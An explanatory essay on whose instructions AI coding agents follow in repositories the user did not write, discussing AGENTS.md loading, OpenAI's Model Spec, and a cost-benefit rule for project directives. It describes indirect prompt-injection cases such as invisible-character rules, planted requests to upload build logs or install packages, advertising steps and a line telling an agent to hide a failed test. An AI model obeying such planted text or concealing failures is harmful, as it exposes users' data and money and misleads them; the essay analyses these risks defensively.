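# Whose instructions an AI coding agent follows in a repository its user did not write

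## Who writes the text an agent reads in someone else's repository

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads, edits and runs software on a person's behalf. People often use one on code they did not write, such as an open-source library, a former colleague's project or a copy of a stranger's work. The people who wrote the code also leave notes, rules and requests in the project, some of them addressed to AI agents, and the agent reads these along with what the user typed. The user has accepted some of this text, or would if asked. Some of it only describes the project, and some serves a person the user has never heard of. The agent has to tell these kinds of text apart, usually without asking the user.

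### Repositories and who can write to them

A *repository* is a folder of files and the history of changes to them. Most programmers keep that history with a program called Git, and open-source projects usually publish it on a hosting site such as GitHub. Each saved step in the history, called a *commit*, is a set of edits with a date, a short message and a name attached.

To work on a project, a programmer makes a *clone*, a complete copy on their own machine. They can change anything in it, and their changes don't reach the project unless they send them back. A *fork* is a copy on the hosting site under the programmer's own account. It looks much like the original, and someone who clones a fork gets the fork owner's edits mixed in with the project's own files.

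A project's *maintainers* have the right to change it. Everyone else is an *outside contributor*. An outsider proposes a change by opening a *pull request*, a proposal to add particular commits to the project's own line of development, its *base branch*. A maintainer who approves the proposal *merges* it, which adds the commits to the base branch. Bug reports and feature requests go in *issues*, which are discussion threads attached to the project. Most projects also have *dependencies*, packages of other people's code that an install command fetches from a public registry.

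| Place | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| The user's clone | At first, whoever wrote the repository; afterwards also the user and any program the user runs |
| The project's base branch | Maintainers, and outsiders whose pull requests a maintainer merges |
| A fork | The fork's owner and anyone the owner admits |
| Issues, pull requests and comments on a public project | Normally anyone with an account on the site |
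| A dependency | That package's own maintainers |

A merge shows that a maintainer accepted a text, but the maintainer may not have written it and may only have skimmed it. An AI agent may have written it. This matters most for *instruction files*, the files in a repository that are meant for AI agents to read, such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or the rules files of the Cursor code editor. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) reprint the prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which include a command that generates a new CLAUDE.md. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven agents and found that the prompt of OpenHands, an open-source agent, directs the model to store lasting facts in AGENTS.md as it works.

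### Three ways in

Barbaste and colleagues write that "an agent is a model plus a harness." The model only takes in text and produces text. The *harness* is the rest of the software, which gives the model its tools and determines what text it receives.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. Unless the harness shortens the record to save space, everything the agent has read during the session stays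 in one growing text, along with the user's request.

Repository text gets into that record by three routes.

The harness can load this text at the start of a run. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex collects instruction files once per run, before doing any work. It starts with the user's own file in their home directory, then goes from the top folder of the repository down to the current one, taking at most one file from each folder and stopping when the total reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. It joins the files in that order, and later ones override earlier ones. So where the two conflict, an AGENTS.md that arrived with a clone overrides the user's preferences for all their projects. But Barbaste and colleagues point out that this precedence holds "only by position", meaning that the later file simply comes later in the text.

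The harness can also load instruction files while the agent works. Mistral Vibe and OpenCode, two other agents in the same study, attach a subfolder's AGENTS.md when the agent first reads a file beneath that subfolder. Google's Gemini CLI likewise adds a subfolder's context files to a tool's output. Codex's loader stops at the current folder, but Codex prompts the model to look for more AGENTS.md files whenever it works elsewhere. A user who checked only the top-level file before starting would not have seen any of these files.

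Everything else comes in as tool output. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, a project's front-page document. The model requests a command that prints the file and receives the text as the result. Source code comments, error messages, issue threads and the documentation of dependencies arrive the same way. In the benchmark runs that Park and colleagues analysed, which mixed programming with document search, agents spent about 43% of their turns just looking for files. They later used only 27% of the tool output they received, but the harness kept all of it until the run ended.

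### What Codex calls an AGENTS.md file

Each message in Codex's opening prompt has a *role*, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. Bolin lists four, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant. The user's typed request has the user role, and so does a message of what Codex calls "user instructions", which the harness gathers from several sources. Tool output is a separate kind of item with none of the four roles.

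According to OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, each AGENTS.md file becomes its own user-role message near the top of the conversation, before the user's request. The message's heading reads "AGENTS.md instructions for" followed by the name of the folder. OpenAI adds that it trained the model to follow these instructions closely. The heading doesn't include the file's author or date, so it does not distinguish a file the user wrote from one that came with a stranger's repository.

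The longer prompt that Park and colleagues captured from Codex in October 2026 includes a specification for AGENTS.md files. It describes them as a way for "humans" to give the agent instructions or tips, without specifying which humans. For every file the agent changes, it must obey each AGENTS.md whose folder contains that file. Rules on code style apply only within that folder "unless the file states otherwise", so whoever wrote the file can extend them. Anything the user types directly takes precedence. The prompt later refers to "user instructions (i.e. AGENTS.md)", as if the two were the same.

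That prompt and the guide disagree about which role the contents of the files get. The prompt places them with the developer message, a role above the user's, while the guide and Bolin's account both give them the user role. The captured session contains no AGENTS.md message that could settle this, but the user role is better supported because the guide spells out the actual message format. On either account, the file ranks at least as high as the user's own words, and only the written precedence rule puts the typed request first.

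The reason for this arrangement seems to be an assumption that users write their own AGENTS.md files. OpenAI's *Best practices* page for Codex presents AGENTS.md as the next step once a way of prompting works, so that users can stop repeating themselves. The label "user instructions" is accurate for a file written that way, but it stays the same when the user clones a repository whose file someone else wrote. Similarly, the starter prompt in OpenAI's guide forbids the agent to undo existing changes it did not make, on the assumption that the user made them.

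Claude Code's prompt does the same. A reminder about credit lines in commits gives a CLAUDE.md rule as an example of "the user's own instructions". The prompt is much stricter about workflows that run many other agents at once, which can be expensive. The agent may launch one only if the user has opted in, by asking in their own words or by invoking a command or setting that calls for it. So a harness can distinguish the user's request from other text.

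Other harnesses treat repository text as suspect by default. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenHands wraps context from the repository in markers that label it untrusted. Hermes, from the company Nous Research, scans each context file for signs of an attack and blocks the whole file on a match. Some tools first ask whether the user trusts the folder. One agent could therefore present an AGENTS.md file to its model as the user's instructions, while another presents the same file as untrusted content.

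### Principals, adoption and injection

A *principal* is a party whose instructions the agent ought to follow. The user is the main one here. The company that builds the agent is another, and an employer who sets rules for its staff's tools may be a third. The maintainers of a cloned library are not obviously principals, because they have authority over their project but not over the user's machine.

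Other people's instructions can still count if the user *adopts* them, either explicitly ("follow the project's contributing guide") or through conduct that fairly implies it. Explicit adoption raises few problems, but implied adoption raises many because people disagree about what cloning a repository or asking for a pull request implies.

*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack in which someone places text in material that an agent reads, so that the agent acts on it as a command. It is indirect because the attacker never types anything to the agent. The table above shows how many of the places an agent reads are open to strangers. An ordinary AGENTS.md works in a similar way, since its author also places text where an agent will find it and act on it. The difference is whether the user has given that author any say in what the agent does, and the model cannot tell this from the text.

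### One bug fix, six lines

Suppose a user relies on an open-source library that turns text such as "3 March, 4 pm" into an exact time. The result is sometimes an hour off for places that change their clocks in spring and autumn. The user clones the library, starts an agent in the folder, and asks it to fix the time-zone bug and prepare a pull request. The user has never opened the project's AGENTS.md. While working, the agent reads six lines of text.

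- **(A)** AGENTS.md contains an instruction to run the full test suite before opening a pull request. It reaches the model at the start. A page on the AGENTS.md format hosted by Mintlify, a documentation service, states that agents run the test commands in such a file automatically. Running tests means running the project's code on the user's machine. Did the user ask for that by asking for a pull request?

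- **(B)** A few lines further down, AGENTS.md contains an instruction to add a "Powered by" credit for the library to the user's other projects. Under Codex's format it arrives in the same message as line A and under the same heading. If line A has some authority, does line B share it?

- **(C)** CONTRIBUTING.md, the project's guide for people who want to help, contains a rule that the maintainers refuse AI-generated pull requests. The agent opens it while preparing the pull request, so it comes in as tool output. Its authors wrote it for human contributors, and it runs against what the user asked for. Does it bind the agent, bind the user, or only give the agent something to report?

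- **(D)** A Cursor rules file holds a line made of characters that an editor does not display, though the model receives them. A person could read the file from top to bottom and miss it. Can a user adopt an instruction they had no way of seeing, and does it matter that a maintainer merged it?

- **(E)** The library depends on another package for its time-zone data. The agent reads that package's documentation to find out how it handles clock changes, and comes upon a direction to use the package maker's paid hosted service. The user never chose this dependency; the library's maintainers did. Is the line technical advice, advertising, or an instruction to spend the user's money?

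- **(F)** The bug has an issue on the hosting site, and the agent fetches the thread because the description of the bug is there. In one comment a stranger asks for the installation of an extra package as part of the fix. Another stranger, in the same thread, wrote the steps that reproduce the bug, which the agent needs. On what ground can it use the second comment and hold back on the first?

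## Arguments for and against treating a clone as acceptance

Line A, the instruction to run the full test suite, is the least alarming of the six, but it still raises the main question of where the agent's authority comes from. The user asked for a bug fix and a pull request, not a test run, and never opened the file that contains the instruction. If the agent should run the tests anyway, its authority has to come from something the user did. One possibility is that the user accepted the project's rules by cloning it and starting an agent in it.

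### The case for acceptance

The user freely chose to work on this codebase and could have read AGENTS.md, a plain-text file at the top of the folder, in a minute. The file is meant for agents, so someone who starts an agent in that folder can't be very surprised when the agent takes notice of it.

A better argument is that someone who asks for a pull request wants work that fits the project, even if they haven't thought of it that way. The project's maintainers have to accept the pull request, and they will judge it by their own rules. If the agent fixes the bug but breaks another feature, and doesn't run the tests that would have caught the mistake, the maintainers will probably send the work back and the user will have gained little.

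A new colleague would behave the same way. People who join a team follow its contributing guide without asking their boss to approve each line, even when they can't see the reason for a rule. If the guide says not to reformat a particular folder, they leave it alone, because whoever wrote the rule probably knows something about the folder that a newcomer doesn't. An agent in an unfamiliar repository is in much the same position.

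Asking the user about every line has drawbacks too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A user who has approved thirty requests will probably approve the next one too, even if it is important.

### The case against

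People may clone a repository to read the code, compile it, copy one function out of it, or find out whether it is malicious. A security researcher who clones malware has not accepted its author's instructions. Because the same command serves all of these purposes, cloning can't show which rules a user has accepted.

The user may also have read nothing, as in the example, or only the top-level file. Even a user who read the file and approved of it has no particular reason to look again, though the project's next update can change it.

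Maintainers mostly want good contributions, which suits the user as well. But line B, the "Powered by" credit in the user's other projects, benefits only the library.

The comparison with a colleague is weaker than it looks, because the colleague and whoever wrote the guide work for the same employer, who wanted the guide followed. A stranger who clones a date library has no employer in common with its maintainers. The agent is more like a contractor whom a client has sent to work in somebody else's building. The contractor follows the site rules on noise and hard hats, but would ignore a notice to send the client's house keys to the building manager, because the manager has authority only over the building.

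If cloning counted as acceptance, anyone who persuaded people to clone a repository could direct the agents on their machines. Attackers would put a lot of effort into this, and the damage would fall on users who had never read the repository's instructions.

Much of the benefit claimed for treating a clone as acceptance doesn't require acceptance. Suppose the agent treats AGENTS.md purely as information and learns from it that the project expects the full test suite to pass before anyone opens a pull request. The user wants a pull request that the maintainers will merge, so the agent runs the tests on the user's authority alone. The same reasoning covers formatting rules and commit message style. Accepting the whole file would add something only for lines that the user's request doesn't call for, such as line B.

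The rule against reformatting one folder still gives the other side some support. The agent can't see how that rule serves the time-zone fix, but it should probably follow it anyway, relying on the authors' knowledge of their own project. It seems fair to assume that a user who requests work on a project wants the agent to defer to the people who know it on how to work on it. This gives those people real authority, but the authority comes from the user's request, and its extent depends on what the request was. Someone who only asked the agent to explain the code has delegated very little.

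### OpenAI's rule on untrusted text

OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar rule. It ranks instructions by authority, starting with OpenAI's own fixed rules, called *root*, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default. Under the heading "Ignore untrusted data by default", OpenAI requires the model to treat any instructions in such material as information, unless an instruction that has authority delegates some of that authority to the material.

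One of OpenAI's examples shows how narrow a delegation can be. A developer gives a customer service assistant a customer's saved preferences, telling it to follow them on style but ignore anything that would change the substance of its behaviour. The preferences include a closing thank-you phrase and a demand for any shipping discount the customer requests. The customer then asks for free shipping. In the answer OpenAI marks as correct, the assistant uses the phrase and refuses the discount. Both lines came in the same block of text, as lines A and B do in Codex, but only the thank-you phrase had authority because the developer had delegated only style.

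Users can also delegate without saying so. When a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, OpenAI expects it to "act in line with instructions in AGENTS or README files" and with relevant code comments. It adds straight away that tool outputs can contain irrelevant or malicious instructions that the user would not want the assistant to follow. The model has to sort them, and OpenAI gives it four ways to treat an instruction it finds there:

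- ignore it, if it clearly has nothing to do with the task;
- follow it, if the user clearly intends it and the risk is low;
- ask, if the user might intend it but it could have serious side effects;
- otherwise act on a best guess, and "loudly call out" the assumption and the uncertainty in the final answer.

Line A fits the second of these fairly well. Anyone who wants to contribute a fix would expect to run the tests, and the user in the example already runs this library's code in their own work.

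To sort the instructions, the model should consider where the text came from and how much the user is likely to know about it and control it. OpenAI illustrates this with a ranking in which an AGENTS.md file "checked into the current directory" is likely to be more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust. The ranking makes sense for a repository in which the user works every day, but much less sense for one cloned ten minutes ago, which is also a download. The user has no more control over that AGENTS.md than over the stray text file, and may know less about it, since they may at least remember downloading the text file. Its presence in the repository shows only that somebody committed it. By OpenAI's test of control and knowledge, the file belongs near the bottom of the ranking, and a line in characters that no editor displays belongs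 lower still.

A second difficulty is that the passage is mostly about tool outputs, but Codex sends the top-level AGENTS.md in a user-role message. Under the Model Spec, unquoted instructions in a user message have the user's authority and need no delegation. Read literally, that would give line B the same authority as the user's own request.

OpenAI's guidance allows a less literal reading. Its definition of the user role covers input from end users and also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If untrusted text arrives without clear markings, the model should try to work out where it begins and ends and treat it as quoted, especially if the user has plausibly not noticed the instructions in it, as with an unread AGENTS.md. But the model then has to infer that a "user" message did not come from the user. OpenAI recommends that developers give the model enough information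 to judge how far to trust each tool and how aware the user is of its output. Codex's heading gives only a folder name, which is far less information than that.

### Later versions, and Claude Code

The October 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes implicit delegation as a clarification and words it more cautiously than the passage does. According to the entry, models may in some cases treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The entries for the December 2025 and August 2026 versions deal largely with teenage users and don't mention delegation.

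The version of 29 October 2026 is a larger rewrite, organised around five values with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions as well as specific instructions, so that they can use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes a new example in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. An agent could handle project rules the same way, by listing in its report the ones it followed.

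Infobae also reports, citing the changelog, that OpenAI updated the chain of command and made controlling side effects a user-level principle. In the October 2025 text it was a root rule, which no user could override. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that user-level defaults yield only to explicit instructions. Users can therefore now tell an agent to worry less about side effects, which is reasonable because it is their machine. However, Codex gives AGENTS.md the user role. If a model mistakes the file for the user's explicit instructions, a line in a stranger's repository could switch off the caution that should protect the user from that repository. OpenAI is unlikely to want this, but preventing it depends on the model distinguishing the file's text from the user's own instructions.

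The treatment of project files has probably not changed much otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. An unread AGENTS.md in a fresh clone is one such case.

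All of this describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. The company says it usually writes the Model Spec to be up to three months ahead of their actual behavior. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the company's statement that current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version.

Anthropic's Claude Code seems to require different evidence of consent for different actions. Its prompt treats a CLAUDE.md rule on credit lines as the user's own instruction, but does not list a line in a project file among the ways to opt in to an expensive workflow. This division is sensible, whether or not Anthropic intended it, because the evidence of consent should be stronger when an action could cost the user more.

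### Five repositories

The arguments on both sides look different depending on the repository. In each example below, the user has a local clone and has started an agent in it.

In the user's own repository, treating AGENTS.md as the user's instruction is nearly always right, because the user wrote the file or had an agent write it, and can change it. The doubtful parts are those the user never read, such as a paragraph an agent added while working or one from an outsider's pull request that the user merged in a hurry. The agent should be careful with odd or risky lines in those parts, but it has no reason to doubt the command the file gives for running tests.

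The comparison with a new colleague holds up in an employer's repository, since the user often is one. The agent should mostly follow the company's AGENTS.md, even though the developer may never have opened it and might dislike half of it. The developer accepted the employer's authority over the work by taking the job, not by cloning the repository, and the employer is arguably a principal in its own right. That authority extends to the company's code and probably to the company's laptop, but not to the developer's private accounts. In a large company, the file may also come from another team that has no authority over this developer. If the developer asks for something that breaks a company rule, the agent should point that out before going ahead.

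Someone who forked a library five years ago and still maintains their own version has worked under its conventions and could have deleted any that annoyed them. That is much better evidence of adoption than a clone, but only for the text they have worked with. Updates from the original project bring in new lines that they may not have read. OpenAI gives a similar warning about a user who delegates authority to a web page that an adversary has altered since the user last checked it. Some of the old lines will also no longer make sense, such as a rule about clearing changes with the original maintainers, who have no say over the fork.

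The acceptance argument is weak for the one-off clone in the running example. The user hasn't read AGENTS.md and may delete the folder tomorrow, so the agent has only the user's request to guide it. A request for a pull request gives it good reason to follow the project's conventions. If the same user had asked whether the library was safe to use, AGENTS.md would be part of the material under review, and an agent that obeyed it would be following instructions from the people whose work it was supposed to check.

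A take-home exercise for a job applicant gives reasons both for and against treating a clone as acceptance. The company sends a repository with a README that sets out the terms, and the applicant has a few days to finish. The applicant wants to satisfy the company, so the company has nearly the final say on what counts as a good solution. But the applicant knows the sender only from a few emails. Anyone can pose as a recruiter, and a person who badly wants a job and is short of time won't be very suspicious. The agent should therefore follow the repository's instructions almost completely on the content of the exercise, but hardly at all on anything that affects the rest of the machine. If the README forbids AI help, the agent should tell the applicant at once, because they would certainly want to know, but it shouldn't quietly enforce the rule against them.

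The clone is the same in all five cases, so it can't explain why the answers differ. The answers depend on how long the user has worked with the text, whether someone else has authority over the work, and what the user has asked for. An agent can usually only guess at some of this, so it has to act on what seems likely.

### A decision rule

Let *p* be the chance that the user would approve a line if they read and understood it. Let *b* be the benefit to them if the agent follows a line they would approve, and *c* the harm if it follows one they would reject. On average, following the line is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Ignoring it is worth nothing either way. So the agent should follow the line when

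*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

The numbers below are only illustrative. For line A, take *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, since an unwanted test run wastes some time and carries a little risk. The threshold is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. Nearly everyone who wants a fix merged would approve of running the tests, so *p* is far above that. The agent should run them and say so in its report.

Now suppose AGENTS.md also contains an instruction to upload the build log to the maintainers' server to help them study failures. A build log is the record of a program being compiled and tested, and it can contain file paths, user names and sometimes passwords. If *b* stays at 1 and *c* is 50, the threshold becomes 50/51, or about 0.98. Even if nine users in ten would agree to the upload, following the instruction is worth 0.9 − 5, or −4.1, on average.

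The agent can also ask the user whether to follow the line. If a question takes up *a* worth of the user's time and attention, asking is worth *pb* − *a*, because the agent then follows the line only when the user approves. Asking beats ignoring the line when *p* > *a*/*b*, and beats following it silently when *p* < 1 − *a*/*c*. With *a* = 0.2, the agent should ask about line A only if *p* is between 0.2 and 0.6, and it is outside that range. For the build log, the range is 0.2 to 0.996, which covers nearly every realistic case. This matches OpenAI's advice to seek clarification when the user might intend an instruction that could do serious damage.

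The rule applies to each line separately, which matters for long files. If a file has forty lines and the user has a 95% chance of approving each one, they would reject two on average.

### Estimating approval when the text may be hostile

The rule depends on *p*, and an attacker can distort the agent's estimate of it. Attackers will write planted instructions to look like something the user would approve, and they will make them more plausible as agents rely more on how plausible a line sounds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception of people through believable stories, more than simple commands to override the agent's instructions. A genuine maintainer might well want build logs, but a thief could ask for them in exactly the same words, so the wording gives an agent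 almost no reason to put *p* at 0.99.

This is a good objection to estimating *p* from the wording, but the agent can also consider who was able to write in that place, whether the user has ever edited the file, and whether the request calls for the action. An attacker has much less control over these. The agent also doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*. If more than about 2% of unfamiliar files with an upload instruction are hostile, then *p* is below 0.98 however well the line reads, and the agent should not follow it silently. For a stranger's repository, the agent usually can't be confident that the rate is lower than that.

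The harm is somewhat easier to judge, because it depends on the action. OpenAI lists side effects that an agent can often recognise before it acts, including spending money, deleting files, expanding permissions and sending requests that contain sensitive data. An instruction to do any of these gets a high *c*, however politely it is worded.

But it is hard to tell what running a test suite will do, because the tests are code and the people who wrote AGENTS.md could have put anything in them. A *c* of 0.5 made sense for line A because the user already runs this library, so running its tests adds only a little to the risk they have already taken. The job applicant has never run any of the sender's code, so their *c* may be closer to 50, and the same instruction to run the tests then needs the same 0.98 as the build log. The agent should ask before running the tests on the applicant's own computer.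 It can run them without asking in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment that it can throw away afterwards, if none of the applicant's files or passwords are in there, since the tests then have little to steal or break.

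## Telling project conventions from instructions that serve the author

A user who asks for a pull request gives the project's authors some say in how the agent does the work, but the agent still has to decide which of their instructions this covers. A *task-serving convention* is a project instruction that helps the requested work fit the project, such as a test command. An *author-serving directive* serves whoever wrote it rather than the user's task.

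### A test for each line

The agent can check whether someone who wanted only to do the user's task well, and in a way that fits this project's conventions, would follow the instruction.

The contractor, hired this time only to fix the time-zone bug, wants the fix to work and the maintainers to merge it, so they run the tests and write the commit message in the project's format. They don't care whether the library becomes more popular or whether its authors find out who uses it. If the contractor would follow an instruction as part of the job, the user would very likely approve of it too, and the agent can treat the request as covering it. The agent should not follow an instruction that the contractor would follow only as a favour to the authors, unless the user agrees.

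The agent should also consider whether an instruction would affect anything outside the repository, such as the user's other projects, accounts or money, or somebody else's server. A user who asks for a fix to one library has said very little about any of these, so the agent should check with them before following such an instruction, even if it would help the task. The pull request also leaves the user's machine, but the user asked for it.

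Finally, the agent should not follow a line if doing so would mean keeping something from the user, and it should tell the user about the line. A user's conduct can't imply consent to an instruction that works only while the user doesn't know about it.

Asking what the contractor would do helps estimate *p* in the decision rule above, and asking about reach helps estimate *c*. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, suggests that people writing AGENTS.md files ask whether knowing an instruction would change what the agent does. That test is good for keeping a file short, but it can't separate conventions from instructions that serve the author, because a "Powered by" rule also changes what the agent does a lot.

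### Real directives, sorted

Build and test commands are nearly always project conventions. OpenAI's Codex has an AGENTS.md file in its own source code, and the version in Codex (2025) lists a formatting command to run before opening a pull request. The version in Codex (2026) also includes an instruction to install "any commands the repo relies on" if they are missing. A contractor would install them, since the other instructions don't work without them. But a new program stays on the user's machine after the task, so the agent should install it in a sandbox or ask first.

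Code style rules also pass. One rule in the Codex file is that the name of every crate (a package in the Rust language) starts with "codex-". The prefix doesn't make anyone's fix work better, but a reviewer would probably send back a pull request without it. The agent often has to guess why a rule like this exists. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) used language models to annotate the instruction files of popular GitHub projects and found that 74.0% of directives came with no reason, so a missing reason is not a sign of bad intent.

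Workflow rules can burden the user. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) collected 40,079 configuration files for coding agents and examined a sample closely. One file limits an agent to ten pull requests a day for each person running it, so that human reviewers can keep up. The rule mostly helps the maintainers, but a contractor would respect it, because overloaded reviewers may not merge the work. If the user asks for fifteen fixes in separate pull requests, the agent should stop at ten that day and explain why.

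Some rules about credit are easy to accept as project conventions. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files*, a draft that is not yet official guidance, contains rules that projects can copy into their own files. One is to keep copyright notices and licence headers with the code they cover. This benefits the original authors, but also the user, who might otherwise break the licence by accident.

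Instructions to promote something serve the author and are not project conventions. The installation guide for oh-my-opencode, an add-on for the OpenCode agent, is written for agents to follow and includes a step, after the installation, to choose a company from a list in the README and "advertise them to the user". A user who tells the agent to follow the guide is asking for an installation, and nobody who only wanted that would include the advertising. Another step is to ask whether the user would like to star the project on GitHub, which is a public endorsement, and to do so only if the user explicitly says yes. This also serves the author but is much milder, since the user decides. If the agent passes on the question, it should say that the question comes from the project, because otherwise the user will probably take it for the agent's own suggestion.

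Instructions about what to report are often the ones a user would like most. Gao and colleagues quote a file stating that the agent's output has been compiled but not tested, with the warning "do not call it working or verified". Another file contains the line "Report facts, then your reading". Both help the user at least as much as the project. A line against mentioning a failed test to the user would work against the user, and the agent should report both the failure and the line. A rule that pull request descriptions must be short limits only what the maintainers have to read, so the agent can still tell the user everything.

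### Harder cases

Some coding agents add a line to each commit that names the agent as co-author. Projects disagree about these lines. In the sample Gao and colleagues read, 6 of the 15 files on crediting AI contained a rule to remove the credit. The contractor would follow whichever rule the project has, because the line makes almost no difference to the user. In the discussion of *doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025), a proposal to add an instruction file to the Bitcoin Core project, one reviewer pointed out that people can easily delete such a line themselves.

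The difficulty is knowing which project's rule applies. Suppose the user cloned a fork whose owner forbids AI credit, but is opening a pull request to the original project, which requires contributors to disclose AI use. The original project's maintainers will review the work, so the agent should follow their rule. It should also tell the user about the conflict, because the maintainers will hold the user responsible if the disclosure is missing.

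A *contributor licence agreement* is a contract that gives a project certain rights in the code contributed to it. If a project requires one, the user probably wants it signed, since the maintainers won't merge the fix without it. But signing has legal consequences outside the repository, for the user and perhaps for their employer, so the agent should tell the user that the project requires the agreement and leave the signing to them.

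The Apache draft comes to a similar conclusion from the project's side. Under its suggested rules, the person who submits the work makes any legal statements about it, and the agent must not claim that the output is original or free of other people's material. The Apache Software Foundation explains that an agent that writes such a claim "has not checked anything". Scientific Python, a community of scientific computing projects, gives similar advice about the "Signed-off-by" line, with which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. It recommends crediting the AI on a separate line but never letting it add the sign-off, because only a human can perform that legal act. So a rule can serve the user's task and still require something the agent shouldn't do itself.

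Telemetry, the automatic collection of data on how people use a program, can help the makers learn what breaks and give users a better program later. According to TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'*, a developer using a Claude Code plugin from the hosting company Vercel was asked to share the text of his prompts while he was working on a project that had nothing to do with Vercel. The plugin delivered the request through instructions to the model. According to the message, the plugin was already collecting "anonymous usage data", which TechRadar reports included the full text of commands. Replying for the plugin's makers on the forum Hacker News, andrewqu wrote that they collect prompt text only if the user explicitly agrees, that one setting turns off all telemetry, and that Claude Code's plugin system had left them no better way to ask.

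This user had at least installed the plugin, unlike someone who has only cloned a repository, but a contractor who only wanted to finish the task still wouldn't turn on data sharing. The data would leave the user's machine now, while the benefit would come months later and be spread over everyone who uses the program. If an AGENTS.md file contained a line about enabling telemetry, the agent should leave telemetry off, or ask the user and say exactly what would go to whom. The agent can attach an error log to a bug report the user has asked it to file, since the maintainers need the log to help, but it should check the log for passwords first.

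A rule like "Do not edit this folder" can usually be treated as a project convention. The Codex file has a similar rule, which forbids the agent to add or change any code related to a particular setting. The version in Codex (2025) explains this seemingly arbitrary rule. The agent works in a sandbox without network access, and the existing code often uses the setting to skip tests that can't run there. An agent that didn't know this might "repair" the skipped tests. Most rules like this are easy to follow even without a stated reason. But if the bug is inside the forbidden folder, the agent can't both follow the rule and finish the task. A good response is to stop and name the rule, as the Apache draft recommends for every rule ("stop and say which one").

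A project's statement of its values is the vaguest case. For *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) searched for instruction files with ethical guidance, inspected 25 repositories and picked six examples to illustrate the practice, so the study can't show how common it is. One file instructs the agent to follow "all guidelines for ethical AI". Treude and colleagues doubt that an agent could work out from this what to do differently, and the line doesn't conflict with anything the user is likely to want, so the agent can read it as background.

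Another, much more concrete file gives the agent a list of names from different cultures and an instruction to look for "different outcomes for same qualifications but different names". If the user is working on software that ranks job applicants, this is an ordinary test command and a good one, but it has no bearing on a time-zone bug.

A third example is a rule to avoid "Moral lectures or unsolicited opinions". The person who wrote it was probably tired of being lectured, and many users would agree with them. But the rule is about how the agent talks to its user, and the people who wrote a cloned project have no particular right to decide that. An agent could also read "unsolicited opinions" broadly and leave out a warning that the project stores passwords in plain text. The agent can follow the rule in its tone, but it should still give the warning.

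### Do conventions serve the maintainers too?

One objection is that every convention serves the maintainers. They write test commands into AGENTS.md because they are tired of broken pull requests. *AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md addition to SciPy repository*, addressed to the maintainers of a scientific computing library, proposes adding the files so that nobody has to instruct each contributor separately. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* presents the AutoGPT project's repository instructions as a way to "keep maintainers in control". The project had around 150 open pull requests at the time, many of them written by agents. If a benefit to the author counts against a line, hardly any line qualifies as a convention, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see what is wrong with line B.

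An instruction can benefit its author and still pass the test, as long as someone with no interest in that benefit would follow it anyway. The author and the user both want a pull request that the maintainers can merge, so a user who has never read the rule would probably agree to it. This shared interest makes it plausible that the user has adopted the rule, and it means the agent doesn't need to know the author's motives, which it usually can't find out.

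The same goes for text that a company writes. Zarzycki found that some software tools insert blocks of text into a project's instruction files. The most common comes from Next.js, a framework for building websites, and is a warning that the framework's current functions may differ from those in the model's training data. The framework's makers and the user both gain from this because fewer people will end up with broken websites, so the line passes.

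The word "acceptably" raises a more serious problem, because maintainers decide what is acceptable to them. They could announce that they will merge pull requests only from people who advertise the library on their own websites, and a contractor who cared only about getting the fix merged might then put up the advertisement. This is why the question about reach is necessary. Following a rule about the contribution itself, such as its format or its tests, is part of doing the work, but only the user can decide whether to meet a demand for anything outside the contribution.

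### What depends on the user's purpose

The test refers to the user's task, so the agent needs some idea of that task to apply it. The AGENTS.md file of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, sets strict limits on AI-written contributions, including a rule that the agent should let users fix issues themselves. In a later version, the maintainers added "Private forks are exempt," so they don't intend the limits to apply to someone changing a private copy for their own use. But the agent sees the same file whether or not the user plans to submit the change to the project.

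A project might also have a rule against editing the folder that contains its telemetry code. Someone preparing a pull request should respect it, but someone who cloned the project to remove the telemetry from their own copy can ignore the rule, as long as the licence lets them change the code.

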